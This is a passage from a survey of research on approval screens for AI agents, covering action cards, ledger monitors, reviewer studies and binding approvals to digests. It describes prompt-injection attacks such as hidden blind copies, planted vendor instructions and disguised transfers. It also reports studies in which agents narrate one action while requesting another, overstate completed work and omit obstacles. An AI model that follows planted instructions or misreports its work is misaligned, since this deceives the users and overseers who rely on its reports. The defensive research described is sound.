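1. The browser marks everything that came from the page as page content, including the names of buttons, to distinguish it from the user's typed instruction.
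2. Before a click that might commit the user to something, trusted code reads the form behind the button. It records where the form will send its data, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload, including values in hidden fields.
3. The browser compares the recipient and the amount with the user's instruction. It raises a warning if an outside recipient or an amount doesn't appear there, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
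4. The browser draws the card in its own window frame, which the page cannot write to, cover or restyle. Deny is the most prominent button and the default.
5. When the form leaves the browser, trusted code compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if they differ.

For the disguised transfer, the card shows a transfer of 5,000 to an address the user never named. The browser decides whether a click commits the user by looking for structural signs, such as a form that submits data, so the label "Save draft" doesn't affect that decision either.

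In step 2, the published pseudocode stores only one recipient and overwrites it whenever it finds another address in the form's fields. For the weekly report, the card shows the collector's address and a warning if the blind-copy field comes last, but shows only the manager if the manager's address comes last. The finished program may handle this better, but a card needs room for every recipient.

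Step 3 relies on matching text. If a user asks for an email to "Sarah" without typing an address, an attacker could match the name by registering an address that begins with "sarah". Irshad and colleagues therefore require the full address or its domain to appear in the instruction. This rule catches the attacker's address, but it can also flag the real Sarah's if hers is outside the user's organisation. They accept these needless warnings as a drawback that a designer can adjust, because the card shows the true address either way.

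They tested the card on 24 scenarios with locally hosted pages, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. The attacks included hidden recipients, an inflated payment, planted instructions and a recipient that changed after approval. A server recorded what each page actually submitted, so the scores don't depend on the agent's report. The totals across five models were as follows:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
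|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| The same card, without marking page content for the model | 0% | 77% |

Agents completed 78% of tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation, so the card did not cause most of the failures. It never blocked a legitimate task. It appeared an average of 0.94 times per legitimate task, but actions that matched the user's instruction needed only a single tap.

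The paper's abstract and results section give a range of 68% to 100% across models for attack success without confirmation, but its introduction gives 80% to 100%. The first range is correct, since the results include 68% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The second fits the other four models and may be left over from an earlier pilot. The 100% comes from a model with only seven counted trials. Data are limited even for the two models that ran the whole suite. Each should have produced 288 trials (24 scenarios, three repetitions and four conditions), but only 133 and 115 counted. The researchers excluded errors and trials in which the model did nothing, as happened when its provider limited requests.

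The larger reservation is that the reviewer was a program. With the ordinary confirmation, it refused only when the description contained an alarming verb that the user's task didn't. With the new card, it refused every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore shows that the warning rule flagged every attack that reached a card and that the check at dispatch caught the rest, but it leaves open whether a person would have read the card. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the accuracy of the description, but the new card also included a risk rating that the ordinary confirmation lacked. A fairer comparison would give the reviewer the accurate details without the rating.

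### Rules for drawing the card

A card can contain every true value and still mislead, because the agent chose many of those values and may have chosen them for how they look. Kodathala and colleagues designed their display rules to address this problem, and they also tested how existing systems behave without such rules.

Some characters appear as blank space, and others reverse the direction of text. An agent can use them to push the harmful part of a value off the screen or to reorder what the reviewer sees. The gateway replaces these characters with visible codes and replaces a long run of blanks with a marker showing how many there are. It truncates very long values and adds a button to expand them. In one test, 3,000 blanks preceded a command that would have downloaded and run a program. The card showed the number of blanks. It also carried a warning, because the gateway flags any call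 that passes code directly to an interpreter.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's server ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation. Kodathala and colleagues used the protocol's Python software to send a 521-character message that included 450 filler characters and a character that reverses text. All of these characters reached the program that would display the message, though that program can still clean the text before showing it. The MCP specification also directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which opens a web address instead of a form.

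An approval card needs to display agent-chosen names separately from its own headings. If it prints argument names and values in the same style as those headings, an argument named "Verified by client" would look like a statement from the mediator. The gateway puts agent-chosen names in a separate section and prefixes each with `arg.`, so the reader sees `arg.Verified by client`. In the MCP test, text that imitated trusted labels arrived intact while the tool paid a different account from the one it described.

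The title of the card lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, whatever field it came from. In a simulation, this full card let 6% of attacks through, compared with 20% for a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as many banking devices do. The simulated reviewer read only the prominent fields and sometimes missed a difference. The shorter card did not show extra recipients or changes to the message body, so the reviewer could not notice them.

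Two different actions must also never produce the same card. If Δ and Δ′ are the descriptors of two actions, the rule is

Δ ≠ Δ′ implies card(Δ) ≠ card(Δ′).

The gateway puts quotation marks around values and names their types, so that the setting `true` doesn't look like the word "true". Elicitation produced identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both went through after the user accepted. The sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a milder version of this problem. It shows the merchant's name, which the merchant chooses, but the signed payment depends on the merchant's identifier, so two merchants with the same name would look alike on the card.

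The rule guarantees only that a difference exists somewhere on the screen. The gateway's card also prints the digest, which changes whenever the action does, but a reader can't tell from a long string of letters and digits that a recipient is wrong. The difference has to appear in a field the reader understands.

Of the ten agent development kits and programs that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length. The kits and programs that pass on structured arguments mostly leave it to the application's developer to display them.

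### Screens that an agent or a tool composes

Some agents produce forms, buttons and charts as well as sentences. A2UI, a format from Google, lets an agent describe a screen as data. The host program builds the screen from a catalogue of trusted components and runs no code from the agent. MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, lets a tool's server supply a small interactive page. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, so the page's code can interact with the rest of the program only through messages that the host controls.

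Both designs limit what the agent's or the tool's output can do to the host, but neither ensures that the text on the screen is accurate. An agent could fill a trusted text component with "Send the weekly report to your manager" and put an Approve button for a different action underneath. A page in a frame could display a perfect copy of the mediator's card within that frame. Polished components may also make a false request more convincing than it would be as a sentence in a chat.

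A click on a composed screen should therefore count only as a proposal rather than an approval. If the user presses "Send" on an agent-designed form, the host turns the click into a tool call. The mediator then holds the call and draws its own card outside the composed area. The agent can still use the form to collect the subject line or let the user choose between two drafts.

### How much a trusted card helps when the agent lies

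Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of false narration using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. They created 609 pairs, each matching a user's task with an injected one. In each pair, the agent requested the injected action while claiming to perform the one the user wanted. All the reviewers were simulated.

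One simulated reviewer compared whatever the card showed with the user's task. With this reviewer, 54% of attacks succeeded when cards were narrated and 3% when they were trusted. The attacks that succeeded with trusted cards all used actions that the policy allowed without a card, such as fetching a web page. The 3% is a best case, because this reviewer compared the card with the gateway's own rendering of the correct call, which no person could do. A less perfect simulated reviewer, tested on a separate set of scripted attacks, approved every falsely narrated action when it saw a narrated card and one in ten when it saw a trusted card.

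Another simulated reviewer believed the agent's words whenever they appeared. With the trusted card, the attack rate for this reviewer stayed at 0.54, because the card showed the agent's explanation alongside the true recipient and amount. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation, the rate fell to 0.05.

The 609 pairs reuse 26 injected tasks, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.65 for the narrated card and 0.00 to 0.11 for the trusted card. These intervals don't overlap, so the benefit for a reviewer who compares is clear within the simulation. It is unknown how many real users compare and how many simply believe the agent.

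The explanation can give the reviewer the agent's reason for acting, which no tool call contains, and removing it might lead people to refuse sensible requests. Language models that reviewed the same cards made almost identical decisions with and without it. For human reviewers, a cautious designer would leave the explanation off cards for payments, deletions and new recipients, where mistakes do the most harm, and offer it on request elsewhere.

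### When the exact command hides its effect

The fields of a call that sends an email come close to describing its effect. Shell commands, the typed instructions through which coding agents do much of their work, are much less informative about what they will do. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an uninformative approval request contributed to the reported harm or weakness.

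Some commands are too long to read. When a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file to confirm it. Other commands are short but don't show what they will do. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains. Zhong and colleagues describe a programmer who approves `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a program in the Rust language. One of the program's outside packages is malicious, and during the build it reads the programmer's private login key and changes the command-line settings. An approval card that displayed the exact command would not have shown either action.

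YoloFS, a file system built for Linux, shows the user what an agent's actions do to files. It places every change the agent makes in a holding area. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the user's files stay as they were. At the end, the user gets a list of files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent also gets such a list after each command and can return to an earlier state.

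Once a program has read a secret, a holding area can't undo it. YoloFS therefore pauses to ask the user the first time a program tries to open a file that the user's rules don't cover. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read a private key, with the exact path and the name of the program trying to read it. This request is much easier to judge than whether `cargo build` is safe.

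Zhong and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted it as part of the job in the other three. One deployment script, for instance, copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The holding area still protected the files, but only if the user looked at the list and objected. The study didn't test whether users would do this, and its projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists were short, whereas a real session could change hundreds of files.

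YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often in both cases. Much of the reduction comes from letting changes inside the project wait for the final review.

For actions that have no draft stage, such as sending an email, *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a dry run, which works out the consequences of a call without carrying it out. It notes that one call can have different effects depending on how the system expands a short name or fills in a missing argument. Suppose the weekly report goes to `finance@example.test`, a mailing list with 40 members. A card based on the call shows one recipient, while a dry run that expands the list can show all 40, including any outside the company. The membership may still change before the email is sent,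 so the mediator also needs to check the list at the moment of sending.

Trial runs can miss effects that come later. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which the reviewer, a language model, receives the command together with a report of its effects. The system instructs the model not to treat the absence of a network connection in the report as proof of safety, and to consider anything the command has set up to run at a later build or startup. A human reviewer needs the same caution, because a statement such as "No files outside the project changed" describes only one run.

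### Marking what the mediator cannot analyse

A mediator that can't run a command in advance must infer its effects from the text. Weng calls the overall goal consent integrity. It requires a trusted path, binding, and trusted code that displays a description with every fact that matters for security, such as where data goes and what the action destroys.

No program can produce such a description for every command, since some commands start compiled programs whose behaviour nobody can inspect from the outside. Weng therefore requires the card to show every fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and to mark anything the analyser can't classify as "uninspectable". The mediator must never present a harmful action as safe. Weng calls that failure a silent approval bypass and sets a target of zero such cases.

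Weng's prototype removes layers of encoding from a command, reads any script that the command would start, and looks for dangerous effects. In one example, the agent describes its action as "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the real command is encoded and would download and run a program. The prototype decodes the command and shows that it executes code from the network. Weng built only the analysis, the display and the link between approval and execution. He assumes that every action is intercepted and that the path to the user is protected, but he did not build either mechanism.

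He tested the analyser on two public collections that other people had compiled. One contains ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, which he turned into 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Result | Abusive commands | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted with a specific danger | about 30% | about 9% |
| Prompted as uninspectable | about 60% | 87.0% |

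The prototype misses its target of letting no abusive commands pass. All those that passed used programs on its list of trusted tools. Many were minor, such as writing to a temporary folder. Weng counts 21 of the 133 as real gaps in the analysis, for example an escape to a command line from inside a text viewer.

Normal commands are the bigger problem. A programmer using this mediator would see "uninspectable" on most cards. In these collections, the mark is more common on normal commands than on abusive ones, partly because the abusive commands mostly use well-known programs, which the analyser is more likely to recognise. A reviewer would learn nothing about danger from the mark and would soon stop noticing it. Adding programs to the trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through, because attackers can misuse trusted programs too.

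Weng concludes that a mediator that only reads commands can be tuned along this trade-off but can't avoid it. He expects better results from tools that observe running programs more closely, down to their individual requests to the operating system. YoloFS already works at that level for files, so it can name the private key that `cargo build` was about to open.

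## Showing the reviewer what the agent has done so far

An accurate approval card isn't enough when the harm depends on earlier steps, as with the salary table that ended up in the weekly report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain and colleagues, gives another example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

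The user allowed emails to the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable, so the email is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when it depends on earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. The blind copy of the weekly report was a local violation, so a complete card was enough to reveal it.

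A card could also preview the attachment. That would help here, because the reviewer could tell single invoices from totals. It would help less if the file had several thousand rows, or if a total wrongly included a supplier the user had excluded. In those cases the reviewer needs to know what the user originally allowed, what the agent is about to do, and how the earlier steps connect the two.

### Five ways to show the history

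| Display | Who produces it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Live screen | The browser or other program that the agent operates | Hidden fields, calls that don't appear on the screen, and anything that happens while the reviewer looks elsewhere |
| Chronological log | The software that runs the agent and records its tool calls | Effects that a tool didn't report, and the connections between entries |
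| File differences | A program that compares saved versions of the files | Emails, payments and other actions that change no file, and the origin of new text |
| Progress summary | The agent | Anything the agent doesn't mention |
| Written reasoning | The model behind the agent | Anything that influenced the action but that the model didn't write down |

Agent programs often offer several of these displays together. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser, has a live view, regular screenshots, a text entry for each action and a short summary of each group of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use it. In one task, the agent compared annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium with daily tickets for a family, and assumed that the family lived outside Washington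 state, although residency affects the price. Only two people noticed the assumption, one because the program had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

A log keeps a record of actions that disappear from a live view, but some displays that look like logs consist partly of descriptions of what the agent did, which can be wrong. In one task, a participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI's entries describe the agent's actions in words. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reserves the term "log" for the sequence of tool calls that the surrounding software records as the agent makes them.

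File differences are easier to check when the work consists of files. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests that a narrow coding agent with tests and a list of differences may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that works through the pixels on a screen. In the invoice case, the differences would show a new file of invoice rows, but not the instruction that the auditor should get only totals.

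Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a purpose that doesn't appear in any tool call, such as an intention to follow the vendor's note. But it may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

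### What agents leave out of their own summaries

The agent's summary is usually the quickest display to read, but it leaves out most of the history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared summaries with logs in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary and asked to list the kinds of action in the session scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

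A summary has to leave some actions out, or it would be as long as the log. A more troubling finding is that the further an agent had departed from its announced plan, the more the sequence of steps in its summary resembled the plan instead of what it had done. When the agent had kept to the plan, the sequence followed its actions. A user who approved the plan could therefore find the summary most reassuring when the agent had strayed furthest. This comparison of summaries with plans covers broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the summaries misstated results.

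Other work shows that agents do misstate results. *MCAIR* (2026) gives a simple definition. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise. Let φ_report be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. The report overstates the work when

φ_exec < φ_report.

The definition describes a mismatch, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An agent that used a substitute method can still report faithfully by disclosing it.

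Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the recorded work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent, for example, merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the healthy result came from the old version. In both cases, a reviewer who looked for signs of real work would have found them.

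Users have noticed such errors too. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. Like the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, these posts can't show how often agents do this. Participants in a survey of 73 experienced users also judged the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice.

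Newer models don't necessarily report better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. An omitted obstacle matters to someone about to approve the next step, because the agent may have worked around it in a way the user would reject.

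Software can check a summary against the record. A detector that Yang and colleagues built from a language model found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms were false. The summary can also be written directly from the record. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a report that cites an entry in the record for every positive statement, so that a reader can check each one.

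### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, which Hossain and colleagues designed for cases like the invoice file, applies this principle when an action needs approval. It consists of an approval screen and a monitor, trusted software that never reads the agent's account of its actions. The design assumes that an attacker can control any document, email or tool response the agent reads, but can't change the user's original instruction, the recorder or the gate that blocks actions.

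The recorder stores each event as

e_t = (o_t, α_t, R_t, E_t, ρ_t),

where o_t is the operation, α_t its actual arguments, R_t the files or other resources involved, E_t the effects that the recorder observed, and ρ_t references to where the material came from. When the agent writes `report.csv`, the operation is a write, the arguments include the file name, and the effect is a new file.

A tracker then works out the ancestry of each file. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. If the agent writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to z_k, the inheritance rule is

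L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k).

The new file's ancestry therefore includes everything in the ancestry of its inputs. Since the agent wrote `report.csv` from the raw invoice rows, L(`report.csv`) contains those rows. If the agent then copied the file to `totals_final.csv`, the copy would have the same ancestry, so the new name wouldn't hide where the data came from. To be cautious, the rule keeps a source in the ancestry even if none of its text reached the new file.

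Before a consequential action *a*, the monitor combines the action with the recorded state S to predict its effect, Φ(S, *a*). It compares that effect with the user's policy P and returns one of three verdicts:

- V(P, S, *a*) = U (unknown) if the ancestry record is incomplete for this action.
- V(P, S, *a*) = B (violation) if Φ(S, *a*) breaks P.
- V(P, S, *a*) = A (allowed) otherwise.

In the invoice case, P permits the auditor to receive totals and nothing else. The verdict depends on what the recorder saw:

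| What the record contains | Predicted effect of the email | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied raw rows into `report.csv` | The auditor receives raw invoice rows | Violation |
| The agent added up the rows and wrote only the totals | The auditor receives totals | Allowed |
| No entry for the step that wrote `report.csv` | The monitor can't determine what the auditor would receive | Unknown |

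A file of totals and a file of copied rows both come from the raw rows, so a monitor that checked only a file's sources couldn't tell them apart and would block the totals the user asked for. The monitor also needs information about how the agent derived the file, which the ledger's monitor checks against the policy.

The "unknown" verdict prevents missing evidence from being treated as proof of safety. But if the conditions apply in the order given, an incomplete record produces "unknown" even when the existing part shows a violation. This makes no difference in the version that Hossain and colleagues tested, because its gate blocks both unknown cases and violations. They also suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer, whose screen would then need to show any known violation as well as the gap in the record.

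The screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the recorded history next to a card with the exact tool, file and recipient. It doesn't show the reviewer the verdict. A consequence statement just above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would send it to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the events behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them.

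This wording is ambiguous because a file containing only totals is also "built from" the raw rows. Stating that the file contains raw rows, copied unchanged, would give the reviewer the information that matters.

### How reviewers did with four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with histories of up to 12 steps. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, with higher scores meaning a more demanding task.

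| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, original instruction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

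Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger instead of the log. Only the second drop shows the effect of organising the facts, because the log and the ledger contain the same ones.

The evidence for that last step is weak. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval includes no effect, running from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The time saving is slightly better supported, at about 5 seconds per decision, with an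 interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

The ledger showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. It might be expected to help most in these cases, because a reader of the log has the most to piece together. Thirty decisions per interface are too few to be conclusive, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses such chains too much. They suggest adding a small diagram of the file's ancestry or a step-by-step derivation.

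Refusals of legitimate requests would matter more in ordinary use, because harmful requests would be much rarer than in the study. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the study's approval rates held, reviewers who saw the ledger instead of the short description would stop about 3 more harmful actions and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. At the study's median review times, they would also take almost five hours longer in total. That may be worthwhile for confidential records, but hardly for routine messages. Approval rates would probably also change as reviewers became used to the task.

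### How often the monitor misses a violation

Hossain and colleagues assumed in the study that the consequence statements were correct. In real use, the monitor has to find each consequence itself, and any it misses will be absent from the statement the reviewer reads. They therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 actions that broke the user's policy and 120 matched harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also wrongly flagged five of the harmless actions.

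The monitor found 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It is therefore less reliable on the violations that a single-action card can't reveal. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor or made its task harder:

| Condition | Cumulative violations found, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 69 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 |
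| No accumulated state from earlier steps | 16 |
| Complete monitor, against attacks adapted to it | 60 |
| Complete monitor, with part of the record missing | 51 |

Without the user's policy, the monitor also raised 15 false alarms in 120 cases, compared with 5 when it had the policy. A general warning about sensitive files is therefore a poor substitute for the restriction the user stated.

In a further test, the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. Two small open models acted as agents, and each completed 120 runs with planted instructions. Blocking reduced the number of runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. The runs repeat 24 attack templates, so they are less varied than 120 different attacks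 would be.

This effect is much larger than the difference between the log and the ledger screen, and achieving it takes none of the reviewer's attention. The result supports using the record to block clear violations first and leaving the cases the monitor can't decide to a person. However, the gate depends on tools that report what they do. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown case lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

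### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check an agent's finished work, which differs from approving an action but also requires finding errors in a long history. They first gave 12 people three kinds of summary and asked whether the agent's answers to web research questions were correct. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a checklist of the task's requirements, along with the agent's assumptions.

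Each display came with different questions, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, and one thought they could have followed a similar process. An outline of the invoice task (read the invoices, prepare a report, send it to the auditor) could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

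The researchers then built a display that linked the checklist to the full history, and compared it with a version of Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Another 12 people judged four answers with each, half of them wrong:

| Measure | Ordinary display | Checklist linked to the history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
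| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the intervals for time and accuracy are consistent with no effect, and the interval for confidence barely rules it out. All participants worked at a large technology company and had experience with agents.

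In the ledger study, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The source of the two summaries may explain the difference. The ledger's screens showed correct consequences drawn from recorded events. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick that looked like the result of an independent check.

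The ledger avoids that mistake by ignoring what the agent writes, but the reviewer has to trust the monitor. A reviewer reading a log can overlook the connection between two steps, and one reading a summary can also accept a false connection or assume that none exists because the summary doesn't mention it. If the monitor lost track of the raw invoice rows, the screen would show an approved recipient with no sign of a problem, and the reviewer would have little reason to search the history. Links to the evidence help only when people follow them, and some participants in the first comparison of summaries didn't open all the screenshots behind a statement.

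Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose testing it by giving reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete consequence statements and measuring how often they notice.

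## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

A correct approval card describes an action that hasn't happened yet. Before it runs, the agent may change an argument, someone may edit a file the action uses, or the agent may try to use the same approval twice. Payment regulators faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. The European rule mentioned earlier, called dynamic linking, ties a payment code to the amount and the payee. Kodathala and colleagues cite Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 as its source.

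Suppose a customer approves a payment of 45 euros to a bookshop, and malicious software then replaces the bookshop's account with another. A dynamically linked code would fail because it is valid only for a payment to the bookshop, while a code that proved only that the customer was present would still work.

An approval for an agent's action has to cover every argument of the tool call, because the agent can do harm through any of them. In a payment, the amount and the payee cover most of what matters. But if an approval for emailing the weekly report covered only the address in the `to` field, the agent could add a blind copy afterwards.

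### What happens without binding

Programmers use the term "time of check to time of use" for the general problem of something changing after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a system in which the user approves a whole session instead of a particular call. After the approval, the agent changed the arguments, reused the approval, or redirected a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. All three attacks succeeded in every trial. Changed arguments and redirected links also succeeded every time when the user approved with a one-time code, because the code was not tied to the call. None of the three attacks worked against designs that bind the approval to the action.

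The researchers expected this result, since an approval that names no action can be used for any action. The problem also occurs outside simulations. The researchers cite 2026 work by Arun Kumar that documented changes after approval in released agent products. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) cites an August 2025 advisory about a code editor that asked users to approve a tool server's configuration once and then accepted later changes without asking again.

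### From the tool call to the stored action

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built handles the weekly report in seven steps:

1. The mediator normalises the call, which means that it converts the call into a standard record, the descriptor. The descriptor contains the tool, the type of effect ("send"), the four arguments with their types, a combined list of recipients, the user, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the agent's sentence about the email.
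2. The mediator writes the descriptor in a fixed order and format. The gateway follows RFC 8785, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for writing JSON, a common text format for named values.
3. The mediator computes the digest h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). Here, Δ is the descriptor, JCS is the fixed format from step 2, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 256 bits from an input of any length.
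4. The mediator stores the descriptor and its digest, and marks the request as pending.
5. The user approves the card drawn from the descriptor, and the approval applies only to h. In the gateway, the user's device signs a value that depends on h.
6. When the agent asks the gateway to proceed, the mediator changes the approval's status from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible step.
7. The mediator runs the stored call.

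The digest lets separate parts of the system refer to exactly the same action. The user's device can sign a short value instead of a whole email, and the mediator can detect any change if the agent resubmits the call. Two different descriptors could in principle have the same digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

On a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the approval, not counting network delays or the user's reading time.

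### Choosing a standard form

Normalisation is necessary because an agent can express the same action in several ways. For example, an email address may contain capital letters, or a file path may be relative to the current folder. The gateway converts addresses to lower case and file paths to full paths. When it runs the action on its own machine, it also follows symbolic links to the real file, so later changes to a link have no effect. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer between agents and their tools, states the general aim that actions with the same meaning should produce identical records, whatever software proposed them.

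The mediator refuses harmless variations if normalisation removes too little, but if normalisation removes too much, two different actions get the same digest and an approval for one permits the other. The gateway reduces web addresses to the scheme (such as "https"), host, port and path. This leaves out the query, the part after a question mark, which can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The reduction is safe only if the executor leaves out the query too.

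The mediator also has to interpret each argument correctly. Tools in the gateway declare a complete list of their arguments and types, and the gateway rejects any call that contains an unknown argument. Calls to a tool without such a list always require approval, and the card includes a warning. A call may contain at most one amount, because a mediator that added a positive and a negative amount might compute a small total and fail to detect a large payment.

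The fixed format in step 2 matters because software can write the same descriptor in several ways, and each version would have a different digest. The subject can come before or after the recipient, there can be extra spaces or none, and the number ten can be written as `10` or `10.0`. RFC 8785 prescribes one way to write each of these.

The following changes to the weekly report show what the digest covers, assuming the user has approved the email to the manager alone.

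| Change after approval | Does the digest still match? |
|---|---|
| The agent adds collector@example.test as a blind copy | No |
| The agent changes one word in the subject or body | No |
| The agent makes the same call from another session | No, because the descriptor names the session |
| The agent lists the same arguments in another order | Yes, because step 2 puts them in a fixed order |
| The agent writes `Boss@example.test` | Yes, because normalisation removes the capital letter |
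| The agent rewrites its explanation of the email | Yes, because the explanation isn't in the descriptor |

### Using an approval only once

An approved action can still do harm if it runs twice. Suppose the agent submits two requests to proceed with a payment at almost the same moment. If the mediator reads the approval's status, runs the payment and only then changes the status, it may read "approved" for both requests and pay twice. Step 6 checks and changes the status in a single operation so that only one request can succeed.

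The mediator must also mark the approval as used before it runs the action. If it crashes between the two steps, the payment may not happen and the user may have to approve it again. If it ran the action first, a crash could leave the approval unused after the payment had gone through.

A lost reply is harder to handle because the bank may have made the payment without the mediator receiving confirmation. Retrying automatically could send the payment twice, so the mediator should check the payment's status with the bank before requesting a new approval.

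Limiting an approval to a single use also depends on where the mediator records used approvals. Two copies of a mediator with separate records could each run the same approved action once. If the record is part of the agent's saved state, restoring a copy from before the approval was used makes the approval usable again. The record therefore needs to be kept outside that state and shared by every program that can run the action.

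In some organisations, the service that carries out the action is separate from the mediator. The gateway can then issue a short-lived token that contains the digest, the intended service, an expiry time and a unique number. The service verifies the token and accepts the number only once. It must also compute the digest of the call it is about to run and check that it matches the one in the token, because otherwise someone could present a valid token with a different call.

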